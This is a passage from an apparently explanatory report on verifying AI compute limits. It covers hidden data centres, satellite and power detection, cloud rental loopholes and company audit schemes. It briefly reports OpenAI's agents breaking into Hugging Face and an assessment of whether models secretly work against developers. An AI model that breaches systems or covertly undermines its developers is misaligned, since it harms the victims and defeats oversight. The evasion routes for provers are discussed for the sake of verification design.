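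Secrets can be pieced together from several documents. Daley thinks that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports and records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers.

The evaluation room would weaken one part of this cycle. The verifier outside receives fingerprints and verdicts, and even a much better AI could not recover the original data from them if the cryptography held. Better software inside the room could improve detection without giving the verifier more information. But the rate at which fingerprints arrive would still show when a site is busy, unless the taps send them at a constant rate. The evaluation room also would not change what the rival learns from satellites and spies.

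Politicians' demands for certainty are harder to meet with engineering. Daley's example is the nuclear test ban, where a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and other signs the tester might leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as decisive. Opponents of a compute agreement could do the same with a leak of a few bits, or with a hidden run too small to matter. Zero-knowledge proofs can limit what a record reveals, but they would not settle that dispute, which is about how much risk a government should accept.

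Daley proposes a design requirement he calls *filterability*. Evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Testers would measure how much information leaks when someone asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but admits that nobody knows whether the approach can work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

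Daley's argument is convincing as a warning about handing over raw logs, but weaker as a claim about verification in general, because a well-tested evaluation room could increase certainty without revealing much more. He wants rivals to test such systems together before their negotiating positions become fixed, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, which he considers far too slow for AI.

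## Which facilities stay outside inspection?

Seals, power meters and evaluation rooms work only where the prover has let the verifier install them. Five groups of facilities could lack them: sites too small to declare, military and intelligence sites with an exemption, sites in countries that have not joined the agreement, computing that a member rents abroad, and sites that a member hides. Negotiators can decide how much computing small and military sites may hold. They know roughly what the large sites in other countries contain, but they have only estimates for hidden sites.

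### Sites too small to declare

An agreement that caps training runs also has to specify which clusters are small enough to ignore. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that four set limits. The four, all from 2025, are the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Two define cluster size in operations per second, which the table converts to H100s at 10^15 operations per second each. The table's times assume 40% utilisation, as in the running example.

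| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Cluster size above which licensing or monitoring begins | Time for a cluster of that size to reach the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 5 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | about 100 H100-equivalents | 790 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 1,000 H100-equivalents | 79 years |

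In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues would also forbid any cluster above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Aguirre would forbid any above about 100,000. The example's five sites, with 20,000 chips each, would therefore be illegal under Miotti's plan but could get licences under Aguirre's.

One small cluster would take years to reach any of these caps, but a prover could combine many. Under the example's limit of 10^26 FLOP, completing a forbidden run within a year takes about 7,900 chips. A prover could spread them across eight clusters just below Aguirre's threshold, about 80 just below that of Miotti and colleagues, or about 500 clusters of 16 chips. Training across so many clusters would depend on methods that exchange little data, which developers have so far tried only on much smaller models. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to make every threshold harder to maintain,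 partly because the methods could also run on consumer graphics cards, which their analysis leaves out.

The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website explain why the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. Very few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the threshold by accident with a few old games consoles. Assuming faster computation than in the example, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 7.3 days to reach 10^22, the level at which a run needs approval. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore easily carry out a run that requires approval without getting it, which the notes describe as a minimal and acceptable risk. According to the notes, even this threshold would be hard to enforce, and the inspectorate might have to lower it to eight.

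Domestic authorities would do most of the searching for small clusters, using compulsory reports, sales records and interviews with technicians, while international inspectors oversaw the searches. Owners might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This could work well in a country whose government wants to find the chips. But if the government itself is hiding them, its police are a poor safeguard, and the notes acknowledge that supervised domestic searches might then give too little assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open the main difficulty for two rivals, which is how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

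### Military exemptions

A government might open its companies' data centres to inspectors but refuse to open those of its armed forces and intelligence services. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political difficulties over detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. But these devices matter less for a cap on training than military data centres do, because processors scattered among vehicles and drones are poorly suited to training a large model together.

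The cap determines how large an exemption can safely be. Under the example's cap of 10^26 FLOP, all unexplained computing has to stay below what 7,900 chips can do in a year. If the state exempts 5,000 chips, they would need about 19 months to complete a training run of that size. The verifier could probably accept that, but only 2,900 chips' worth of computing would remain to cover camera failures, measurement errors and everything else it cannot explain. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the whole allowance is 79 chips, or two and a half racks, which is too small for any useful military data centre.

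A partial exemption would be easier to accept. Inspectors could count the chips at a military site and seal the spare ones without learning what the others were doing, much as New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers. The verifier would then know the largest training run the site could perform. The state would also have to list its exempt sites in advance, so that it couldn't call an undeclared cluster a military site after inspectors found it.

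### Chips in other countries

An agreement limited to the United States and China would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would probably overtake the two countries within a couple of years unless they enforced the agreement globally. The researchers propose using sanctions, export controls and access to AI infrastructure to bring other countries in. Export controls can keep new chips from a country that refuses, but they don't affect the chips it already has.

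Some of these countries host very large sites. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a public database from a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranks DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, fifth in the world by the power its computers can draw, at 473 megawatts (MW). If its chips do as much computing per megawatt as those at the two largest American sites, they are equivalent to between 370,000 and 560,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 FLOP in five to eight days. The site is publicly known, but inspectors would have no right to enter it if Malaysia stayed out of an agreement.

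A member could also rent computing in such a country. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) warned that cloud computing made it easier for advanced computing located outside China to "leak" to users there. Renting is normal, so it is not suspicious in itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use, and that Chinese companies can also rent abroad. Epoch counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so a complete list of owners would still not show who was training on the chips.

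ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a "Know Your Customer" scheme that would require cloud companies to identify their customers. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only two of the eight proposals include such checks, and only Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Even with these checks, a developer could split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally between five cloud companies, each of which would see a job of 2×10^25 FLOP and have no reason to report it. To detect this, the agreement would have to count computing by customer as well as by site, but cloud companies in non-member countries might refuse to supply the figures.

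### Finding a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the task into three problems: preventing violations on monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each, they ask whether the best available measures still work as violations require less computing.

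Inspectors can have a monitored site of any size switched off if they cannot tell what it is doing. Governments that lose track of new chips can halt production at the handful of plants that make them. There is no such last resort for undeclared chips, because someone has to find them first. Smaller sites are harder to find and could be in more buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity would fail first. They expect secret chip factories to become feasible too if thresholds fall far enough, but a factory would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centres it supplied.

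This conclusion is about how quickly each task gets harder as thresholds fall, so verifying monitored sites may still be hard today. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips and that governments carry out the measures properly, and many provers would grant much less access. They also don't recommend putting all research into detecting hidden sites, since progress there may be harder. But by their count, the plans of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Aguirre contain no measure for finding hidden sites, although both set caps that a hidden site could break.

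Larger data centres are easier for satellites to identify by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of building but draws about 10 MW, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

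The claim that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW rests on a single study of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. The study also looked at sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Aircraft would provide sharper pictures, but only of the same exteriors, and the suspected state can close its airspace.

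Electricity records offer an independent check, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. At 10 MW, however, many sites fit this pattern. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand. Millions of American businesses use as much power as a 0.1 MW data centre. The records are therefore most useful in combination with pictures, because they can show that an ordinary-looking building uses an unusual amount of electricity. But only the utility has the records, and a state that wants to hide a facility can tell the utility not to share them.

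Supplier records trace chips to a buyer. They do not depend on how a building looks, so they can reveal missing chips even if these are scattered in small lots. But they usually give the owner's name without an address, and small sites leave fewer building permits, company documents and other papers that could supply it.

People who know about a hidden site can reveal its location. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own, with satellite pictures as a supplement. They also say that the effectiveness of all three is unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. If each of 200 insiders had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. With 20 insiders, it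 falls to 18%. The real figures could be lower because a state would choose its staff for loyalty.

Intelligence agencies can combine all these leads with informants and intercepted messages. Intercepts alone would reveal little about a training run, because its heaviest data traffic stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are no use for searching a whole country. An accusation based on secret sources would need a challenge inspection to back it up.

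| Site size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How it looks to a satellite if nobody conceals it | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very conspicuous | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Distinctive cooling equipment | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or hotel | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Like any building with air conditioning | 79 years | 289 days |

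If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a single site that could finish a forbidden training run within a year is close to the size that satellites can find. A site with a hundred chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much a state could hide. They write that Epoch had located facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. The chip counts are actually in H100-equivalents, and the 15% is a share of an older, smaller total. It comes from Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later Epoch analysis, put the share at 26% on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million out of 20.2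 million. By 16 September the database covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing at 86 sites, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*, and it has since grown to 96 sites.

Epoch AI, a small research group, has found almost half of the world's AI computing from public sources. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, satellite pictures and permits among them. The other 56% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites and has not finished looking. But finding these sites is weak evidence that Epoch could find one that a state wanted to conceal, since most of their owners announce their data centres and apply for building permits. A secret site with 20,000 H100-equivalents would be unannounced and would draw about 20 MW, compared with an average of 157 MW for the 96 sites Epoch found.

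The figure for owners is also less useful than it seems, because Epoch estimates each company's share from sales, company statements and analysts' reports and does not follow individual chips. Epoch can assign so many chips to owners because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten count as untraced, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. They think further work could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, and they take this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

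An upper limit of a million is not very reassuring, because that is about the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in Epoch's database by computing power. The true figure could also be higher, since a buyer in the records may have passed the chips on.

Smuggled chips show how much this could matter. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so including them would raise that total by somewhere between 9% and 89%. If the smuggled chips were all in one cluster, they alone could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at the low estimate and in less than three days at the high one. But the Chinese government may know about chips that were hidden from American customs officers. Many may be working in ordinary commercial data centres, and China could declare them if it joined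 an agreement. If it left them out, its suppliers' official sales records would not reveal them.

The most explicit estimate of how much AI computing a determined state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario built around a verified agreement between the United States and China. The estimate, quoted in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Team members had different intuitions and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

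The 0.1% figure is the optimistic end of the interval. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, 0.1% is about 20,000, or one site in the running example. The other end, 1.4%, is about 283,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in ten days. The group's median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. For 1.5 million to be at most 1.4% of the total, the world must have more than 100 million by then, so the estimate refers to a much larger stock of chips than today's.

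Summaries of the plan sound more confident than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that states could declare. Neither figure contradicts Epoch's 44%, because two cooperating governments would have the manufacturers' customer records and Epoch does not. But both figures are forecasts for a search that nobody has carried out.

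### What 20,000 hidden chips could do

Under the example's assumptions, 20,000 undeclared chips used only for training would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. In two years they could complete five such runs or one run of 5×10^26 FLOP. Leading developers also need computing for research and for running their models, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) sets out to estimate these uses alongside training. If a secret project spent half its chips' time on experiments, a 10^26 FLOP run would take 290 days, and the project would have few chips left for running the finished model.

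Whether a secret project with 20,000 chips matters depends on what other developers are allowed to do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 20,000 chips would be a little over 1% of one leading company's capacity. If declared developers may keep building larger models under supervision, the secret project would fall further behind over time. This is part of the case for Plan A, under which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

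The argument is much weaker under a strict cap or a pause. OpenAI's 1.7 million chips give it no advantage in training if no run may exceed 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site could pass that limit in five months and keep going, while rivals that complied could not. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could train a model with 250 times the permitted compute in a year. A strict agreement therefore needs a better search for hidden sites than a permissive one, even if the number of hidden chips is the same. Even so, one large run does not guarantee a decisive advantage. The secret project would have a small staff, few experiments and no customers whose use of the model would reveal its faults.

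Gains in training efficiency help the hidden project because it needs fewer chips to reach the same level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years, and the 20,000 chips could train it in 16 days instead of 145. The number of chips needed to train it within a year would fall from 7,900 to 2,600 after one year and to 880 after two, when a site would need no more cooling than a hotel.

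Other trends put a hidden site at a disadvantage. Its chips wear out, and it cannot easily replace them if governments track new production. Where declared developers are free to expand, the site also falls behind them in hardware. Epoch estimates that the power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A pause would stop declared developers from pulling further ahead, but the hidden site's chips would still wear out. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods to slow the gains in efficiency, although a state that hides a data centre could also hide researchers.

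The parties could lower the agreement's limit to offset efficiency gains. In the illustration, they would have to cut the limit of 10^26 FLOP to a ninth in two years to keep the same level of ability out of reach. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters a ninth of the size, which satellites are little help in finding.

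## What audit access do AI developers give today?

No treaty yet lets one country's inspectors count the chips in another's data centres. AI companies admit some outsiders because of new laws and promises the companies made in September 2026. These outsiders mostly examine how models behave and how developers manage risk. Hardly any are asked to find out how many chips a company uses and what all those chips are doing.

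### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. The developer must also keep records of the training compute, training time and energy used. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026 and has issued its first binding requests for information. If the records are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who may get access to the source code. A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

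The Commission could use these powers to check the size of a declared run, for example by comparing the reported FLOP with the training time and energy. The powers cover documents and models but do not include a right to enter a data centre and count chips. The Act does not cover systems made exclusively for military use, and it may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Commission could therefore confirm that a declared run took 6×10^25 FLOP without knowing about a run the company never declared.

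California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is the same figure as in the running example. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not require them to hire any or to publish their compute totals. State laws are only now beginning to make audits compulsory. California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

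Two federal bills would also require reports on models that companies use internally. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can speed up AI research. Neither bill had become law when they wrote. They point out that companies don't have to disclose most information about how far they have automated their research, so they release little or none of it.

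### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have promised more than the law requires. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. As a first step, he wanted them to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day.

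On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

OpenAI named its first assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to the statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does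 what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

None of these assignments involves measuring OpenAI's total compute. METR might be able to work out the size of the run it is studying, but it would need a list of all the other runs to know whether anything was missing.

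The access is also narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it does not meet the pledge.

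Limits like these may be tolerable in a study of a model's behaviour, but they would ruin a compute audit, because an auditor who sees only approved projects cannot find an unapproved one. Time is another constraint. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. The records of every job run on a company's chips would contain far more material than that.

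Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his other proposals, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Both steps are promises not to use chips for particular purposes, and the public cannot check whether Anthropic keeps them.

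| Arrangement | Who checks | What they may see | Training compute or data centres | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, models, source code | Compute of declared models; no chip counts | In force |
| California's SB 53 | State authorities | Published frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | Compute decides who is covered; no total to report | In force |
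| White House accord | An external auditor | Internal safety controls | Not in the reported terms | Signed; voluntary |
| OpenAI's pilot | Four research organisations | Selected models, code, data and staff | Some training runs; no total | Started; voluntary |
| Anthropic's pledge | Independent evaluators | Internal systems and training processes | Training processes; no promise of a total | Started; voluntary |

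### A record of every chip-hour

The most detailed plan for auditing all of a company's computing comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any promise to slow down depends on such an audit, because a company could break the promise on chips that nobody was watching. To check a waiting period like Anthropic's, the auditor would have to confirm that no internal job on the declared chips used the new model and that the company had no undeclared chips.

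In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this could work. They measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. At the speed in the running example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, out of the 876 million that 100,000 chips provide in a year.

The company first logs every job, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For customer requests, it includes which model was used, the amount of text and whether the result will be used in training. In one sample entry, a researcher uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to run a training program on a collection of web text.

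The company then converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and classifies the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen want "capabilities" work to include anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes training, experiments with algorithms, data preparation and any inference that supports these.

Classifying compute by purpose would also cover reinforcement learning, which can look like ordinary inference in power readings, because a truthful log would show that the answers were generated for training. This depends on the company's honesty, since the company writes the log.

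| Use of compute | Example without a slowdown | Example with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, results not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, results also used for training | 2% | about 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share that goes into making AI more capable (the second and fourth rows combined) falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen's actual recommendation is stricter. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They expect this to be too little on its own and would use the year to prepare a more lasting agreement.

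The company would publish the split perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classified as other research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in that category was really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share was 1%, the chance would be 26% for one report but over 99% for a year of reports. These odds assume that someone reading an honest description would recognise the misclassified project.

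Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the framework that SB 53 already requires, then later move it to financial reports or another channel with heavier penalties. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its own safety policy separate. A compute report could similarly become a legal formality that has little to do with how the company makes decisions.

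### Idle chips and private conversations

Chips count as idle if they are switched off or unused, for example because they are spares, out of service or newly arrived. If the running example's 100,000 chips were idle 7% of the time, their unused capacity would be about 8.8×10^25 FLOP a year, a little less than a training run at the limit would use. A company could hide training by reporting busy chips as idle. A power meter would expose this fairly easily if the chips were supposed to be off. Spares that are powered up and ready to take over are harder to check without some record of their activity.

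Auditors also cannot read the text from customers with a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Dean and Larsen's log would still contain the account, the model and the amount of text. The auditor could check that the GPU-hours used were plausible for that amount of text, and that somebody outside the company paid for it. But without a transcript, it is hard to tell whether a customer was asking for help with bookkeeping or a contractor was producing training data for the company.

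In the example without a slowdown, serving customers takes 21% of the computing. If half of that fell under such agreements, the auditor would have no transcripts for about a tenth of the company's compute, which in the running example is more than one run at the limit. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests a compromise, "ZDR-lite", in which a trusted language model in a closed system reads the conversations, but only for purposes fixed in advance. ZDR-lite is designed for safety monitoring, but it might also let an auditor check the purpose of a customer's job, if customers agreed.

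### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to cheat. In a supplement on robust auditing, they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They say they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

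The effect of the 6% error depends on whether it is a share of the compute a company reports spending on capabilities or of its total compute. If the company reports spending 15% of its compute on capabilities, the true share is at most about 16% in the first case but could be 21%, well over the cap, in the second. A verifier would be safer planning for the second case.

On that reading, the 100,000 chips in the running example could do about 7.6×10^25 FLOP of unreported training a year, which is below the limit of 10^26 but 76 times a limit of 10^24. Real companies are larger. OpenAI has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of them, or 102,000 chips, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP about every four weeks. An audit with a 6% error might therefore be good enough to show that a company has moved most of its chips to other work, but not that it has stayed below a fixed limit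 on single runs. Even if OpenAI fully complied with a 15% cap, it would have 255,000 chips left for capabilities work, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 11 days.

The figure also depends on the auditor knowing about all the company's compute. Suppose a company declares 1.7 million chips and secretly uses another 170,000 elsewhere. A perfect audit of the declared chips would miss about 9% of the total. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about outside compute and the misclassification of capabilities work, because staff could exploit either without telling an outright lie.

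Misclassification is hard to measure because honest reviewers can disagree about a project's purpose. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning might make the model safer, but it could also produce excellent training data. Dean and Larsen would count such a project as capabilities work, which closes a loophole but forces some safety research to compete for the capped share. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that deciding which activities to count is a key difficulty, and that the rules should be hard to game without discouraging companies from managing risk. Those aims conflict here. I expect a broad definition would be easier to audit, since the company would gain little by arguing that a project was partly about safety.

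### Auditing a company and auditing a rival state

An auditor can compare a company's records with those kept by chip makers, cloud companies, banks and electricity suppliers. The company does not control these businesses, and a court can order them to hand over their records. Employees can go to a regulator or a journalist, and executives who mislead investors may face prosecution. A company is also less likely than a state to be able to extract secret keys from chips.

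A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty could pressure most of those witnesses and have its intelligence service rewrite the logging software. Dean and Larsen's method starts from the company's own logs, which a rival state would have little reason to trust without an independent check such as network taps or repeated computation. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that such tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

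Company audits could still be useful practice for verification between hostile states, for example by testing rules for classifying jobs or investigating discrepancies. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* separates the technical problem of securing equipment against a particular adversary from process problems, such as agreeing on what the equipment should check and what to do when it is wrong. The technical problem is much harder between hostile states, but the process problems also arise when METR audits a friendly company.

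In some ways a company audit is weaker than a treaty. OpenAI can end a voluntary programme, whereas a state that expelled treaty inspectors would break a commitment to another government, which could respond in kind. Competition law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight warn that American courts could treat an agreement between rival companies to slow down together as an illegal agreement to restrict output, so the companies may need the government's involvement or new legislation.

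### Rented and partner-run chips

Since OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on other companies' chips, an audit of their own buildings would miss most of their computing. Dean and Larsen's log covers the compute a developer uses, whoever owns the chips, and their sample entries include Google and Amazon chips as well as Nvidia's. Renting can make an audit easier, because the cloud company has its own record of the hours it sold. If a developer logs 50 million GPU-hours but its suppliers billed it for 60 million, the auditor knows that 10 million are missing from the log.

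This works only if the auditor knows all the suppliers. A developer could pay a contractor to run experiments on the contractor's chips and buy only the results, so no GPU-hours would appear on its bills. It could also do research with another company's publicly available model, as Lifland points out. When a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own chips for its own customers, the cloud company may hold the detailed records. A complete audit would have to cover all these partners, some of them in other countries.

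A new American export rule puts part of this duty on data centre operators. Under the rule, issued on 16 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A data centre that does not answer questions about its customers comes under suspicion of a violation. At the running example's speed, 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but 38 days to reach 10^24.

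ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent from abroad about a fifth of their country's AI compute and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. An inventory of data centres in China would miss all of this rented compute. The licences could help fill that gap if the Commerce Department enforces the rule, but ChinaTalk is unsure that it will. The rule does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

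## How do the proposed verification models differ?

No single technique can verify a limit on training, so an agreement has to combine several. Its drafters decide how much access inspectors get, what keeps recording after they leave, and which chips nobody will check. Four published designs differ widely on these questions. The measures American and Chinese officials have announced so far are weaker than any of the four.

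### Six overlapping layers

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to verify many possible rules on large AI projects, including military limits. One such rule would require developers to test how much each frontier model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. For any of these rules, the verifier must first find out which models, data and code the prover used, and can then run the required test on them. The scheme does not cover projects too small to use thousands of chips for several months.

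The evidence would come from six layers:

1. Security features inside the AI chips log what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange.
3. Power meters and other sensors indicate how much work the chips did in total, while separate, trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
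6. Intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

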